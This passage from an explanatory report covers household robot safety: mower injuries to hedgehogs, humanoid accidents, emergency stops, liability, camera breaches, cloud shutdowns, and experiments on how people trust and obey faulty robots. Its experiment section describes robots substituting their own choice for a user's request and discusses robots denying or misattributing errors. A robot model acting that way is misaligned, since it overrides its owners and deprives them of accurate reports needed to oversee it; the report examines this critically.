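This argument depends on knowing the day of the injury. The Swiss municipality of Binningen warns in *Mähroboter* (2026) that people find most injured animals days later or not at all. Such delays would hide any drop in injuries on Sundays. Robot mowers probably cause many of the cuts, since the tests show that they can, but the figure of 370 is neither a count of mower accidents nor an estimate of the total.

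### Night bans and cameras

Rasmussen and colleagues advise owners to mow only in daylight and to check the lawn for animals first. German animal welfare and environmental groups want a nationwide ban on night mowing, and by February 2026 more than 160,000 people had signed a petition for one, according to a Bundestag paper. Some German towns already restrict night mowing. *Occurrence and Characteristics of Cut Injuries in Hedgehogs in Germany* notes that German law already forbids injuring or killing hedgehogs, but this is hard to enforce against an owner who was asleep at the time.

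A night ban is easy to follow because the owner only has to change the schedule, but it moves mowing to the hours when children play outside. The safest time for both animals and children is during the day while the children are indoors, which again requires somebody to check before the robot starts.

A safety label for mowers might eventually make such bans less necessary. Rasmussen and colleagues propose running each model at dummy hedgehogs of two sizes, 60 times per size. A mower would fail if its blades injured a dummy even once, and could be labelled safe only if it never drove onto one. This is much stricter than the original tests, in which a model with no injuries in ten attempts could still have a true injury rate of about one in four. A mower that injures one hedgehog in a hundred would still have about a 30% chance of completing all 120 trials without an injury.

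Husqvarna's *Questions and answers about robotic mower safety* responds to the 2021 study by saying that the company's models have the safer features in various combinations. In 2026 Husqvarna launched mowers with a camera and software that identifies objects on the lawn. The Bundestag paper reports considerable progress in recent tests, especially by mowers that combine cameras with laser sensors. In an earlier test, however, five models did not reliably avoid hedgehog-sized obstacles. Germany still has no standard test, so buyers can't easily compare these claims.

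### Humanoid accidents in 2026

The reported humanoid injuries of 2026 happened at public events. In February, a Unitree G1, the model that Gatsby often sends to clean homes, fell over and hit a man in the face, drawing blood. Ta Nea's *Ρομπότ χτύπησε παιδί κατά τη διάρκεια επίδειξης* (2026) reports that the robot struck him as it fell, but a social media post in the same article says it kicked him while trying to get up. If the post is right, the software for recovering from a fall caused the injury.

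*The Moment a Child Approached, a Kick to the Stomach* (Lim, 2026) reports that another G1 injured a child in March when it swung its arm during a dance at a festival in Shanxi. The best-known accident happened at an amusement park in Xinjiang and became public in early June. A G1 was performing a martial arts routine when a small boy leaned in, and its spinning kick hit him in the stomach. He doubled over in pain but reportedly had no serious injury.

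Lim estimates that the kick had a force of about 100 newtons, the weight of a 10 kg object. This may well be too low, since the impact of a moving metal leg also depends on its speed and how quickly it stops. Ta Nea also cites a lawsuit in which a former Figure engineer alleged that the company's robots were strong enough to fracture a skull.

Libero Quotidiano's *Il robot G1 di Unitree colpisce un bimbo con un calcio rotante* blames the accident on missing barriers and the robot's closeness to the crowd, and Mandiner's *Botrány a robotbemutatón* (2026) also stresses keeping spectators at a distance. Distance would have prevented this accident, but it can't work in a home, where the robot has to pass people in a hallway or hand them things. A cleaning robot has no reason to do a spinning kick and usually moves more slowly, but it works within reach of people for much longer, and an arm reaching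 for a towel can hit a child who walks up from behind.

The accidents can't be used to estimate how often humanoids injure people, because videos of failed stunts spread quickly and nobody has counted the shows that went well. The lack of reported injuries in homes is little evidence of safety, since few homes have had a humanoid in them.

### Why a two-legged robot is hard to stop

At the World Robot Conference 2026 in Beijing, a humanoid robot lost its remote connection during a demonstration and fell on its back. Its limbs kept jerking, and staff had to pin it down to switch it off, according to a column in Mint. The columnist wants home robots to have a physical switch that cuts power to the motors without relying on Wi-Fi, the cloud or the robot's software.

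Such a switch would have been ideal in Beijing if somebody could have reached it, because the robot was already on the floor. Using one on a standing humanoid is more dangerous, because the robot stays up only while its motors keep correcting its balance.

Without those corrections, a standing robot behaves roughly like a broom balanced on its end. If it starts at a small angle *θ*₀ from vertical, its angle after *t* seconds is approximately:

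*θ* = *θ*₀ cosh(*t* / √(*h*/*g*))

Here *h* is the height of the robot's centre of mass and *g* is the acceleration due to gravity. If the centre of mass is 70 cm high, a 1° lean grows to about 20° in one second. A real robot's knees would also fold, so it could fall faster. If the centre of mass of a 35 kg robot drops by half a metre, the fall releases as much energy as a 10 kg sack dropped from 1.75 metres. That could seriously injure a toddler or a frail person, even if the robot isn't carrying a pan of hot water.

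Machine designers distinguish between stops that cut the power immediately and stops that bring the machine to rest under control. Applied to a humanoid, each has a weakness:

| Type of stop | If the controller works | If the controller is faulty |
|---|---|---|
| Cut power at once (category 0) | A standing robot falls | The motors stop, but a standing robot falls |
| Sit down, then cut power (category 1) | Safe if there is room | The robot may never sit down |
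| Stand still with power on (category 2) | The robot stays up | The robot can start moving again |

A sensible compromise is to let the robot try to sit down, and have a separate circuit cut the power if it hasn't done so within a few seconds. Brakes or resistance in the joints could slow the fall. A few seconds is too long if the robot is crushing somebody's hand, so it would still need a second button to cut the power at once. The person pressing it would have to decide whether a fall was less dangerous than waiting.

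A stop button on the robot's back is of little use while its arms are thrashing, and a wireless one can fail when the connection does. If the robot instead stops whenever it loses the signal, it has to sit down safely every time the Wi-Fi drops. Tau's customers have to rely at least partly on the remote operator to stop the robot safely, and an owner alone with a humanoid may have nobody to help restrain it.

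### Safety standards and liability

The international safety standard most relevant to home humanoids is ISO 13482, which dates from 2014 and covers personal care robots, including mobile servant robots. ISO has been working on a revision that covers service robots more broadly. A separate standard, ISO 25785-1, covers robots that have to balance actively, but it was still a draft in 2025. It applies to industrial robots, so even when finished it won't settle how a humanoid should stop next to a child in a kitchen.

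If a robot injures someone in the United States, the victim can argue that its design was unsafe, that this robot had a manufacturing fault, or that the company failed to warn of a danger. A product liability lawyer writing on Mondaq argues that design claims become difficult when a robot keeps learning after the sale, because the design that caused the injury may not be the one the customer bought. The lawyer considers failure to warn the easiest claim to bring at present, for instance if a company didn't explain when its robot might fall over or grip too hard.

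The problem may be smaller than this suggests. If a company such as Tau trains a new version of its model and sends it to its robots, it has chosen to change their design. The victim's lawyers would need to find out which version was running and get the sensor data and the logs of the robot's decisions, all of which the company usually holds. The company may argue that the owner misused the robot or failed to supervise it. The Mondaq article predicts this defense, based on earlier lawsuits over Tesla's Autopilot.

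The EU's new Product Liability Directive, which applies to products that go on sale after 9 December 2026, addresses the question more directly. It treats software as a product and requires courts to consider a product's ability to keep learning. A manufacturer also can't escape liability by showing that a defect arose after the sale if the defect came from an update under the manufacturer's control.

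## Camera leaks, intrusions and lost cloud services

Most household robots stay connected to their makers' servers, so makers can change the software long after the sale. The connection can also let a stranger look through the robot's camera, or leave the owner with an app that no longer works. Owners can rarely prevent either problem, and they may never find out about a stranger who keeps quiet.

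### What runs on the robot, in the app and on the servers

A robot vacuum does its most urgent work on board because it can't wait for a reply from a remote server when it reaches the top of the stairs. It may also recognise obstacles without outside help. A reader's comment on Schneier on Security's *Deebot Robot Vacuums Are Using Photos and Audio to Train Their AI* quotes an article about vacuums made by the Chinese company Ecovacs. According to the article, the recognition software should run offline on the robot to protect privacy.

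The app is mostly a display and a remote control. On many models, a command to clean the kitchen travels from the phone to the maker's servers and from there to the robot, even if the owner is standing next to it. These servers are "the cloud", and they often belong to a company such as Amazon that rents out computing. A typical division of the work looks like this:

| Place | Functions | If the servers fail or close |
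|---|---|---|
| Robot | Driving, avoiding stairs and obstacles, a run started with the button | Usually continue |
| Owner's app | Choosing rooms, drawing no-go zones, showing the map | Usually stop, because the app reaches the robot through the servers |
| Maker's servers | Checking who owns the robot, passing on live video and voice commands, sending updates | Stop |

Schedules and maps can be in any of the three places, so owners often can't tell in advance what they would lose. Makers also partly choose this division. In February 2026, *Unauthorised persons had access to new DJI vacuum robots* (Keller, 2026) reported that current vacuums hardly work without the cloud. In October, *DJI adds new privacy setting to its robot vacuums* (Wilmot, 2026) reported that the drone maker DJI had introduced a Local Data Mode, and that its Romo 2 vacuum could keep working offline.

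Running more software on the robot makes a cloud outage less serious, but it doesn't guarantee privacy. A robot that recognises a sock without using the cloud can still send the picture to its maker as training data.

### How pictures from test Roombas reached Facebook

In December 2022, MIT Technology Review reported that workers in Venezuela had shared at least 15 pictures taken by Roombas inside people's homes. One showed a woman on the toilet and another a young boy on the floor. The pictures came from development robots that iRobot used to collect data for its J series before the vacuums went on sale.

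The reporter, Eileen Guo, told Marketplace that the robots sent the pictures from testers' homes to iRobot's servers, and that iRobot shared them with contractors such as Scale AI in San Francisco. Scale AI hired people to label the objects in each picture, because recognition software needs thousands of labelled examples to learn what a cable or a chair looks like. In this 2020 project, the labellers posted some of the pictures in online groups where they talked about work. One labeller had put a black circle over the woman's face, but nobody had hidden the faces in the other pictures, according to passages of the investigation reproduced by the Business & Human Rights Resource Centre.

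iRobot replied that no customer's data was involved. The people in the pictures were paid data collectors and employees who had signed consent agreements, and its chief executive, Colin Angle, wrote that the company needed such images to train its robots. It ended its contract with Scale AI and said it had notified the people who appeared in the 15 pictures. It didn't answer when asked if it would notify other testers.

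Nearly a dozen testers then contacted the magazine. MIT Technology Review's *Roomba testers feel misled after intimate images ended up on Facebook* (2023) examines what they had signed. Under the main agreement, about 1,300 words long, they had to accept that iRobot could use video, images and audio for purposes including "machine learning and object detection". None of the forms they shared contained a notice that other people would look at the pictures. iRobot's spokesman replied that tests involving labelling had their own terms, and that these testers might not have taken part in the work in question.

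The company also encouraged testers to remove anything sensitive from the rooms where the robot ran, "including children", which is a lot to ask of a family whose robot runs several times a week. Albert Fox Cahn, who directs a privacy organisation, pointed out that the agreement also had one person consent for everyone in the home. Testers received gift cards worth $30 to $120 in return, with one getting $30 for three months of daily data.

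iRobot is right that the case doesn't show a leak from robots on sale. But its reply deals mainly with permission to collect the pictures, and the testers had a better complaint about what happened afterwards. iRobot had promised in the agreement to vet its contractors and bind them to strict confidentiality. A tester named Igor, who works in IT for a bank, thought the company had disclosed the recording responsibly. He still objected that a contractor could copy the pictures out of the system.

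The journalists received 15 pictures, but more could have leaked. The same risk exists wherever a company sends household video to outside contractors for processing, as Tau does with footage from its cleaning visits.

### Ecovacs vacuums that shouted at their owners

In May 2024, Daniel Swenson, a lawyer in Minnesota, was watching television with his family when his robot vacuum began making a noise like a broken-up radio signal. In the app, he saw that a stranger was using its live camera and remote control. He reset his password and restarted the robot, but soon afterwards a voice began shouting racial slurs through it, according to Global News' *Hacked U.S. robot vacuums are yelling racial slurs, chasing pets*, which draws on an investigation by the Australian Broadcasting Corporation.

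Swenson worried that the robot could have filmed him or his children undressed, and he moved it to the garage. Tom's Guide's *Hackers hijack Ecovacs robot vacuums to shout racial slurs and chase pets* reports that on the same day another Deebot X2 chased a dog around a home in Los Angeles while its speaker shouted abuse. Five days later, a third one shouted slurs at its owners in El Paso until somebody unplugged it.

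Nobody knows how many robots the intruders reached. These three owners noticed because the intruders wanted them to. An intruder who only wanted to watch would have kept the speaker silent, and Swenson would have had no reason to open the app. In Cyber Daily's *Robot vacuum cleaners yell racial slurs, chase pets after cyber attack* (2024), one owner guesses that his intruder was a child or a teenager.

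Ecovacs was slow to take the problem seriously. In August 2024, after the takeovers but before the press reported them, it told the technology site TechCrunch that it would not fix flaws security researchers had found in its robots, and that users did not need to "worry excessively". When the takeovers became public in October, Ecovacs said it had found no evidence that anyone had hacked owners' accounts or breached its systems, but it promised a security upgrade for the X2.

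The upgrades followed before the end of the year. In November, Ecovacs' *Security Advisory* (2024) listed new software for several models, including the X2. A second *Security Advisory* (2024), dated 17 December, announced better protection for live video from the company's vacuums and lawn mowers. Owners had to install a newer version of the app to get this protection, so anyone who ignored the notice may have kept the old weakness. Ecovacs later released fixes for further flaws, and CISA's *ECOVACS DEEBOT Vacuum and Base Station (Update A)*, a notice from the US cybersecurity agency, states that updates exist for all affected devices.

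### Nearly 7,000 DJI Romos

In February 2026, a software engineer named Sammy Azdoufal was trying to steer his new DJI Romo with a PlayStation controller when he found that he also had access to nearly 7,000 other Romos in 24 countries, according to Popular Science's *Man accidentally gains control of 7,000 robot vacuums*. As far as anyone knows, the case involved no malice.

He could see live video, switch on the microphones and obtain floor plans. The robots' internet addresses also showed roughly where they were. According to a social media post quoted by Popular Science, an outsider could also move the robots, which numbered more than 10,000. The higher count may include DJI's home battery stations, which shared the same servers.

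Azdoufal reported the problem to the technology site The Verge and demonstrated it. PetaPixel's *Someone Remotely Accessed the Cameras in 7,000 DJI Robot Vacuums* (2026) describes how he used a serial number to find a Romo that a Verge journalist had reviewed. He produced an accurate plan of the journalist's flat and opened the robot's live video. DJI had already told The Verge that it had fixed the flaw.

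DJI's *Security and Continuous Improvement* states that the company found the problem itself in late January, that two outside researchers then reported it, and that DJI installed updates automatically on 8 and 10 February. DroneXL (2026), a drone news site, attributes the contradictory demonstration to the first update not having reached all of DJI's servers. At least one other weakness was still unfixed on 17 February. In March, DroneXL (2026) reported that DJI had fixed a problem with the camera's PIN by the end of February, was planning a broader upgrade, and had paid a researcher $30,000 for one discovery.

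None of these accounts mentions an owner who noticed anything. DJI says the activity it detected came mainly from researchers' tests, and that it found no evidence of anyone misusing the data. Both claims are probably true, but they depend on DJI's own records, and the company had just said, wrongly, that outsiders could no longer access the cameras.

Owners who had chosen the Romo for its privacy would have had little warning of this flaw, which they couldn't have found by reading the box. DroneXL had praised the robot at its European launch for storing maps locally instead of in the cloud, yet Azdoufal obtained floor plans. DJI lists three security certifications for the Romo, including one for the EU's rules on radio equipment, but doesn't say in its statement whether the robot had them before the flaw came to light.

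A mistake of this kind in a humanoid robot's servers would be worse, because the robot can open doors. NEO's owners approve each remote operator's access themselves, but this protects them only if nobody can bypass the approval step.

### A day without Amazon's servers

On 20 October 2025, an outage in Amazon's cloud computing service disrupted many online services. OPB's *Amazon cloud computing outage disrupts Snapchat, Ring and many other online services* (2025) reports that the first signs appeared at about 3:11 a.m. on the US east coast. Amazon traced the problem to its domain name system, which converts web addresses into the numerical addresses that computers use to find each other.

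Roombas were among the devices that could not connect during an Amazon cloud outage, according to This Week in Security's *Amazon's cloud outage takes much of the internet down with it* (2025). The robots and their owners' Wi-Fi were not at fault, but an owner who hadn't heard about the outage could easily have wasted time restarting both. Some people also found that Amazon's Alexa speakers weren't working, so households that used them to control their robots could have lost voice control too.

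Pressing the button on the vacuum should still have started it, so for most owners the outage meant a day of less convenient cleaning. A similar outage would be more serious for someone who relied on a care robot like Giraff-X for reminders.

### Neato's five-year promise

Vorwerk, a German company, closed its American subsidiary Neato Robotics in 2023 and promised to keep the cloud service for Neato's vacuums running for five years. The service lasted less than half that long after the closure. Neato Robotics' *Announcement* (2025), dated 6 October, told owners that the company was phasing out the service. After 18 November, owners would be able to operate the robots only manually, according to Tech Edition's *Neato cloud shutdown leaves robot vacuums limited to manual operation* (2025).

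Owners could still clean the whole home by pressing the button once, but they lost the app, schedules and the map functions that let them send the robot to particular areas. *A Cloudy Future*, published by Fight to Repair, a newsletter that campaigns for repairable products, describes this loss as more troubling than the Amazon outage. That is fair, because Amazon's customers got their service back.

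Little changed for owners who always ran the robot through the whole flat. But an owner who had used zones to keep it away from a dog's water bowl had to go back to moving the bowl or blocking the robot's way, much as the Atlanta households had done with their first Roombas.

Switching to other software didn't help either. The program Home Assistant lets people run smart devices from their own computer, but its link to Neato's robots also went through Neato's cloud. Home Assistant's *Neato Botvac* warns that nobody can set up the link on a new installation, and that existing links may stop working when the cloud shuts down.

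The closure also lowered the robots' value. heise online's *Vorwerk shuts down Neato cloud* describes an owner, Helge Mayr, whose two vacuums were worth €18 each afterwards. He ordered a Roborock and swore off Vorwerk's robots. Almost 4,700 people signed a petition asking Vorwerk to restore the service, publish the software so that owners could maintain it themselves, or at least open the robots to programs such as Home Assistant.

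Vorwerk answered that the old system no longer met security and data protection requirements. It had considered publishing the software but decided against it for the time being, citing the work of separating out the intellectual property, legal questions about robots still under warranty, and overlaps with its other products. These are real obstacles, but Vorwerk had known since at least 2023 that the service would end one day and could have started removing them then.

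In April 2026, Vorwerk offered some owners a free replacement, the Kobold VR7. According to Neato Robotics' *Vorwerk launches voluntary exchange program for Neato customers in Europe*, the offer covered only people in Europe who had bought their robot in or after May 2023 and had actively used the cloud functions. Someone who had bought the same robot a month earlier did not qualify, although the five-year promise had covered both buyers.

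### iRobot's bankruptcy

iRobot, which makes the Roomba, filed for bankruptcy protection on 14 December 2025, two months after Neato's announcement. It still had 42% of the US robot vacuum market, according to Fortune (2025). Its main manufacturer and lender, the Chinese company Picea, was to take it over. Fortune reported that in the worst case a Roomba would still clean, but without an app or a cloud connection.

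The worst case hasn't happened. iRobot (2025) said it expected no disruption to the app during the bankruptcy, and in January iRobot (2026) announced that Picea had completed the purchase. By September, iRobot (2026) was presenting a new vacuum, the Roomba Duo. A company that wants to sell new Roombas has a strong reason to keep the old ones working, at least for now. If it ever stops supporting them, most owners would have only the button to control theirs, though some with technical skills could run theirs by other means, as *Roomba Maker iRobot Enters Bankruptcy* points out.

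The sale also gave iRobot, which holds customers' data, a new Chinese owner. To keep the data separate from that owner, iRobot set up a US subsidiary with its own board of US citizens and a data security officer. Outsiders can't easily judge whether the separation works, and customers had no say in the sale.

### When a child's companion stops talking

A robot vacuum can still clean without its cloud service. Moxie, a companion robot for children made by the American company Embodied, could not hold a conversation without its servers because it depended on language models that ran in the cloud. According to AppleInsider, parents faced explaining to their children why the robot had stopped working, until people found ways around the missing servers.

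A workaround like this may restore conversation, but a family has to hear about it and manage to install it. The robot may also answer differently if the new software uses another language model or has lost the record of earlier conversations, and a child could notice the difference more than an adult would.

The attachment some Atlanta owners felt to their Roombas is a poor guide to how children react to losing a companion robot. A Roomba is there to clean the floor, and most of those owners would probably have been content with another that cleaned as well. Parents buy a companion robot hoping a child will become fond of it, so the better the robot has done its job, the more damage a shutdown does. How long the children's distress lasted, and whether a revived Moxie helped, would be worth studying before more companies sell such robots.

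### What owners could do

The owners' options differed more than the technical causes did:

| Case | How people found out | What they could do themselves |
|---|---|---|
| Test Roombas | From journalists, or from iRobot if they were in the 15 pictures | Keep people and private things out of view beforehand; nothing afterwards |
| Ecovacs | Strange noises, shouting, a robot chasing the dog | Unplug the robot or shut it away, then install updates |
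| DJI Romo | From the news | Switch the robot off until DJI had repaired its servers |
| Amazon outage | The app or voice commands failed | Press the button and wait |
| Neato | A notice from the company | Press the button; ask for a replacement if eligible |
| iRobot bankruptcy | From the news | Carry on as before |
| Moxie | The prospect of a robot that no longer worked | Explain it to the child; try a workaround |

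Unplugging a robot keeps intruders out but also prevents it from cleaning. Keeping it offline from the start is better if it still works well without a connection. An offline robot doesn't receive automatic software fixes, so its owner would have to reconnect it now and then to install them. Covering the lens would block the camera but leave the microphone on, and many vacuums need the camera to avoid obstacles.

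People can do more before buying a robot than after. They can check whether it makes a map and keeps a schedule without an account, and how long the maker promises to run its servers. Neato made such a promise, but its customers still lost their app.

### Which laws apply

European data protection law makes a company responsible for the household images it collects, which includes storing them securely. iRobot's test agreement acknowledged this duty. Cahn told MIT Technology Review that Americans have no equivalent protection when a company sends their data abroad. Several American testers hadn't known that their data would leave the country.

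The EU's Cyber Resilience Act, as adopted in 2024, adds duties for manufacturers of nearly all connected products. From 11 September 2026, they must warn the authorities within 24 hours of learning that attackers are exploiting a flaw in a product. Most of the other duties start on 11 December 2027, including providing security updates for a support period of normally at least five years.

Under these rules, Ecovacs would probably have had to report the takeovers once it knew of them. DJI might not have had to report the Romo flaw as an attack if no one but well-meaning researchers had used it. That would be a notable gap for owners, since the cameras were just as exposed.

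The US Federal Communications Commission added DJI to a list of national security risks on 22 December 2025, before the Romo flaw became public. DroneXL reports that the decision followed a government finding about foreign-made drones, so it provides little evidence about the security of vacuums, and none about those from other countries.

Security law may not help owners if their robot's maker wants to leave the market. The law can require a company to fix flaws without requiring it to keep an app running, and the fixes make an old service more expensive to maintain. Vorwerk gave stricter security requirements as its reason for closing Neato's cloud. Even if that was partly an excuse, other companies with ageing robots will face the same costs. Requiring companies to let their robots work without the servers before shutting the servers down would protect owners better than another promise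 of five years' support.

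## Experiments on how people judge and correct a failing robot

Owners who give up on a robot have usually seen it fail in several ways, so home studies can't measure how much any one failure mattered. Experimenters can show the same failure to dozens of people and compare them with others who saw a different failure or none. But most participants only watch or read about somebody else's robot for a few minutes.

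### Bets on a robot arm

Violette and colleagues had 326 people bet on a robot arm that was supposed to put a disposable plastic water bottle into a bin. The researchers didn't tell the participants that a person was steering the arm to make it fail exactly as planned.

Each participant started with $10 and watched three videos. Before each video, they bet $2 on either the robot or a coin toss and rated their confidence in the bet from 1 to 5. Betting money gave them a reason to judge the robot honestly rather than politely. The researchers used the answers to score perceived reliability, which is how dependable a person judges the robot to be. The score was the confidence rating, made negative if the person bet on the coin, so it ranged from −5 to 5.

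The first video showed a success, one of five failures, or one of those failures followed immediately by a success. The other two videos always showed successes. The table gives the average change in score after the first video:

| First video | Failure only | Failure, then success |
|---|---|---|
| Slip: pushes the bottle without gripping it | −3.40 | +0.23 |
| Lapse: reaches for the bottle, then freezes for 15 seconds | −2.46 | +1.60 |
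| Mistake: puts a marker pen in a mug | −1.68 | +1.13 |
| Mistake: throws away a stapler | −0.67 | +0.61 |
| Mistake: throws away a reusable thermos | +0.19 | +1.93 |

A success without any failure raised the score by 1.31.

Slips and lapses seem to do the most damage, but the evidence that the type of failure matters is weak (q = 0.068 after correction for multiple tests, just above the 0.05 threshold for strong evidence). Only about 30 people saw each failure, and the gap between slips and lapses is well within the margin of error. The thermos video also makes mistakes look more harmless than they are, because 42% of its viewers thought the robot had done its job. Violette and colleagues added the stapler and marker videos for this reason. They suggest that viewers gave the robot partial credit for getting the stapler into the bin, whereas some who saw the marker video thought the robot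 was disobeying.

There is much stronger evidence that success restores people's confidence. Videos that ended in failure lowered the score by 1.64 on average, and those that ended in success raised it by 1.12. The difference is about 0.6 standard deviations, a medium-sized effect. The researchers could not detect any effect of an earlier failure if the robot succeeded in the end.

After the three videos, participants made a final choice with no money at stake, and 95% chose the robot with a confidence of at least 3. Those whose first video ended in failure still gave it a lower score (3.88 against 4.58). The failure could have done lasting damage, but the gap may also be because the others saw three successes instead of two.

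### Groceries on the wrong table

A robot can also fail its user by deliberately doing something other than what the user asked. In *REX*, Lee, Praveena and Mutlu (2024) studied this with 162 people online. Each read one of six stories in four versions.

In one story, somebody comes home with the shopping and tells the robot to put it on the kitchen counter. But the counter is being painted, and another member of the household has told the robot to keep things off it. In the first version, the robot does nothing and gives no reason. In the other three, it puts the groceries on the kitchen table, and only the explanation differs. The percentages below cover all six stories:

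| What the robot does | What it explains, in the grocery story | Action appropriate | Explanation helpful |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | Nothing | 25% | 14% |
| Uses the table | The request conflicts with a rule | 48% | 58% |
| Uses the table | Why the counter is off limits | 68% | 83% |
| Uses the table | Why the counter is off limits, and why it chose the table | 77% | 93% |

The groceries end up in the same place in the last three versions, but people were much more likely to approve when the explanation was fuller, and their trust and satisfaction also rose. Given only the vaguest explanation, one participant wanted to know which rules the robot meant. By a rough calculation from the published statistics, the version of the story accounted for about a third of the variation in each person's trust ratings, a large effect.

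The design probably exaggerates the benefit of explaining, because everyone read all four versions and could see what the shorter explanations left out. The online study also had no version in which the robot moved the groceries without saying anything, so it can't separate the benefit of acting from the benefit of explaining.

The grocery story is an easy case because a table is nearly as good as a counter, and only 11% of participants' answers called the robot's choice inappropriate. Participants objected more often to other substitutions. When a robot that couldn't walk the dogs opened the back door to let them out, 65% objected. When another couldn't go outside to pick flowers and filled the dining room vase with flowers from the living room, 52% objected. A third robot couldn't clean the kitchen table because somebody was using it, so it cleaned the counter instead, based on the user's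 routine. In that case 37% objected, and one person called it "creepy".

Lee and colleagues then invited 24 people to question a real robot about its actions in similar stories, eight for each kind of risk. Seven of the eight who considered risks to safety called them severe, and five didn't want the robot to improvise at all. In the stories about extra work, people tolerated toys sorted into the wrong places. They were much less forgiving of a robot that spilled the groceries while trying to open a door, and would have preferred it to stop and call them. A sensible rule would let a robot choose an alternative by itself only if the owner can easily undo the result.

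A robot's explanations can cause a problem in a shared home, because they reveal to one resident what another has told the robot. This doesn't matter if someone told it about wet paint, but it could if a teenager had asked it to stay out of a bedroom. Three participants suggested that a household might have to agree on such limits.

### Orange juice in a plant

In *Would You Trust a (Faulty) Robot?* (2015), Salem, Lakatos and colleagues tested whether people would obey a robot that had just made errors. Forty people aged 19 to 60 came one at a time to a house that the University of Hertfordshire keeps for robot research, supposedly to have lunch with a friend. The friend was still out, so the friend's robot greeted them. The robot worked properly for one group, but for the other it carried out a selection incorrectly and sometimes drove in the wrong direction.

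The robot then asked each visitor to throw away a pile of unopened letters, pour orange juice into a plant, and pick up the friend's laptop to look up a recipe. It gave them the password to log in. People who had seen the errors rated the robot as less trustworthy, but the two groups did not differ significantly in how often they did what it asked. With only 40 people, the experiment could have missed a moderate difference.

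*Exploring Human Compliance Toward a Package Delivery Robot* (Washburn, Shrestha and colleagues, 2022) reports that 27 of the 40 participants poured the juice. The University of Hertfordshire's *With robot helpers entering our homes in the not-too-distant future* gives a compliance rate of 89.4%, which can't be a share of 40 people but does match 143 of 160 requests, four for each person. If the university calculated it that way, people carried out the other three requests 116 times out of 120. This fits another finding of the experiment, that people were more willing to do things they could undo, such as putting letters in a bin, than things they couldn't, such as pouring juice into the soil.

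### Why people obey a robot they don't trust

*Towards Safe and Trustworthy Social Robots* (Salem, Lakatos and colleagues, 2015), by the same team, sorts the participants' explanations for what they had done. Twenty-six of the 40 (65%) wrote that they had simply followed instructions. Eight mentioned that they were in an experiment, and six expressed regret. Some thought of the robot as an extension of the researchers, so they could consider it unreliable and still pour the juice because they trusted the university not to let them do real harm.

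Washburn and colleagues suggest that volunteers find further requests harder to refuse because they have already agreed to one by joining a study. In their own small study, students followed a delivery robot through a library, and none opened the emergency exit where it stopped. But this robot only beeped, which was not a clear request to open the door. When it nudged the door, all three students who saw this thought the robot was malfunctioning.

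Whether people obey a robot also depends on what it asks them to do. In *More Than Trust*, Weerawardhana, Akintunde and colleagues (2024) showed 46 people videos of robots giving instructions and asked if they would comply, and why. When the robot had a human-like upper body, 93% said they would follow it out of a building during a fire alarm, 66% would unplug another robot's cable if it asked, and 25% would hand over their ID. Some of their reasons had little to do with how well the robot worked, for example, that its shoulders were broad enough for a policeman.

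People also respond to a robot differently when they are in a group. In an experiment by Serena Booth, a robot asked people to let it into a student residence. The robotics news site Robohub reports that lone individuals did so in 19% of trials, and groups in 71%.

Geiskkovitch, Seo and Young (2015), in *Autonomy, Embodiment, and Obedience to Robots*, found that about half of participants continued a tedious task under a robot's direction after saying they wanted to stop. They suspect the robot's apparent authority was the reason. It is less clear whether authority explains the Hertfordshire results. Washburn and colleagues write that nobody there cited the robot's authority, but Salem and colleagues report that a few participants brought up Stanley Milgram's experiments on obedience.

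Questionnaires can also understate trust. *The Effect of Voice and Repair Strategy on Trust Formation and Repair* (2025) reports that people playing a game trusted a robot more when it had a modern synthetic voice, but said the opposite when asked.

An owner who notices a robot's faults, and even complains about them, may still follow its instructions without checking them. This can be dangerous in a household. Salem and colleagues give the example of a robot that repeats a reminder for the same dose of medicine, so that a person with dementia takes it twice.

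### What a robot can do after a failure

In *Having The Right Attitude*, Esterwood and Robert (2022) counted three studies in which a robot's apology repaired trust and three in which it did not. They later combined 22 studies that compared some form of trust repair with none. In *Study finds robots struggle to repair broken human trust*, Hindi (2025) reports that apologies still didn't always work.

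Apologies may do more for people's mood than for their confidence in the robot. *Impact of Robot Facial-Audio Expressions on Human Robot Trust Dynamics* (2025) describes an experiment that measured trust after a success, a failure and an apology. The robot's performance affected trust most. The apology made people feel better about the interaction but only partly restored their belief in the robot's abilities. After as few as two errors, people were less willing to give it tasks. *Would You Trust Me Now?* (2025) adds that apologies work better on people who are trusting to begin with.

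Matching the apology to the error may help. In *Toward Study on the Effects of Robot's Humorous Apology on Human's Trust*, Kim, Cha and Jo (2026) plan to test a robot's humorous apologies in an online warehouse simulation. They expect humour to help after a minor error but to lose its advantage or backfire after a serious one.

*Trust violations due to error or choice* (2025) found that explaining an error restored every measured aspect of trust, while explaining a deliberate choice restored only belief in the robot's ability, not in its goodwill or integrity. The robot that put the groceries on the table also made a deliberate choice, but it did so to respect another resident's wishes, which may be why people accepted its explanation.

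Experiments have produced conflicting results on whether a robot should take the blame for a failure. *When Robots Say No* (2025) cites a navigation experiment in which blaming outside causes restored trust best. But *WSM-Aware HRI* (2026) cites other experiments in which an apology that accepted responsibility worked fairly well after every type of failure tested.

Denial is even harder to assess because it caused more discomfort than an apology in *Would You Trust Me Now?* but repaired trust in the game with the synthetic voice, as a promise or a justification did. Even if denial repairs trust, it is bad for owners because they need to know about an error to decide how closely to watch the robot.

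*WSM-Aware HRI* reports that trust falls more sharply when a robot breaks a promise than when it fails again after a simpler remedy, and that apologies and explanations become less effective as failures accumulate. In *Modeling Trust Dynamics in Robot-Assisted Delivery* (2025), a robot that has made a wrong delivery blames a smudge on its cameras and promises that the error won't happen again because a member of staff has cleaned the lens. A home has no such staff, and if the real cause is low sun through the patio door, the robot could break its promise the next afternoon.

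After a failure, a robot's actions seem more promising for repairing trust than what it says. In *A robot should compensate for its mistakes* (2025), a robot repeatedly let its human partner down, and compensation was the most effective remedy, increasing trust and willingness to work with the robot again. Tau's free second visit to a dissatisfied customer is a commercial example of such compensation.

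Visible repair, in which the robot corrects its own failure, has the clearest support, because in the betting experiment it made up for even a slip. Violette and colleagues cite research suggesting that such repairs work best when the robot makes them automatically. A robot can make them only if it is able to do the task.

A robot that can't correct itself can ask for help, which is useful if the person knows what to do. Museum visitors in Lincoln could usually free the tour guide robot with a push, but could rarely help when it was lost. Asking also gives some of the work back to the owner, so a robot that asks every day may be tiresome even if it asks politely.

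### Do errors make a robot more likeable?

Some experiments suggest that a flawed robot can be more appealing than a perfect one. Salem and colleagues describe earlier work in which a humanoid that occasionally made the wrong gesture seemed more human and more likeable, although it was less reliable. In *To err is robot*, Mirnig, Stollnberger and colleagues (2017) deliberately programmed a social robot to make errors. Kannan, Yu and colleagues report in *Would You Trust a (Partially) (Faulty) Robot?* that participants in that study preferred the erring robot to a flawless one.

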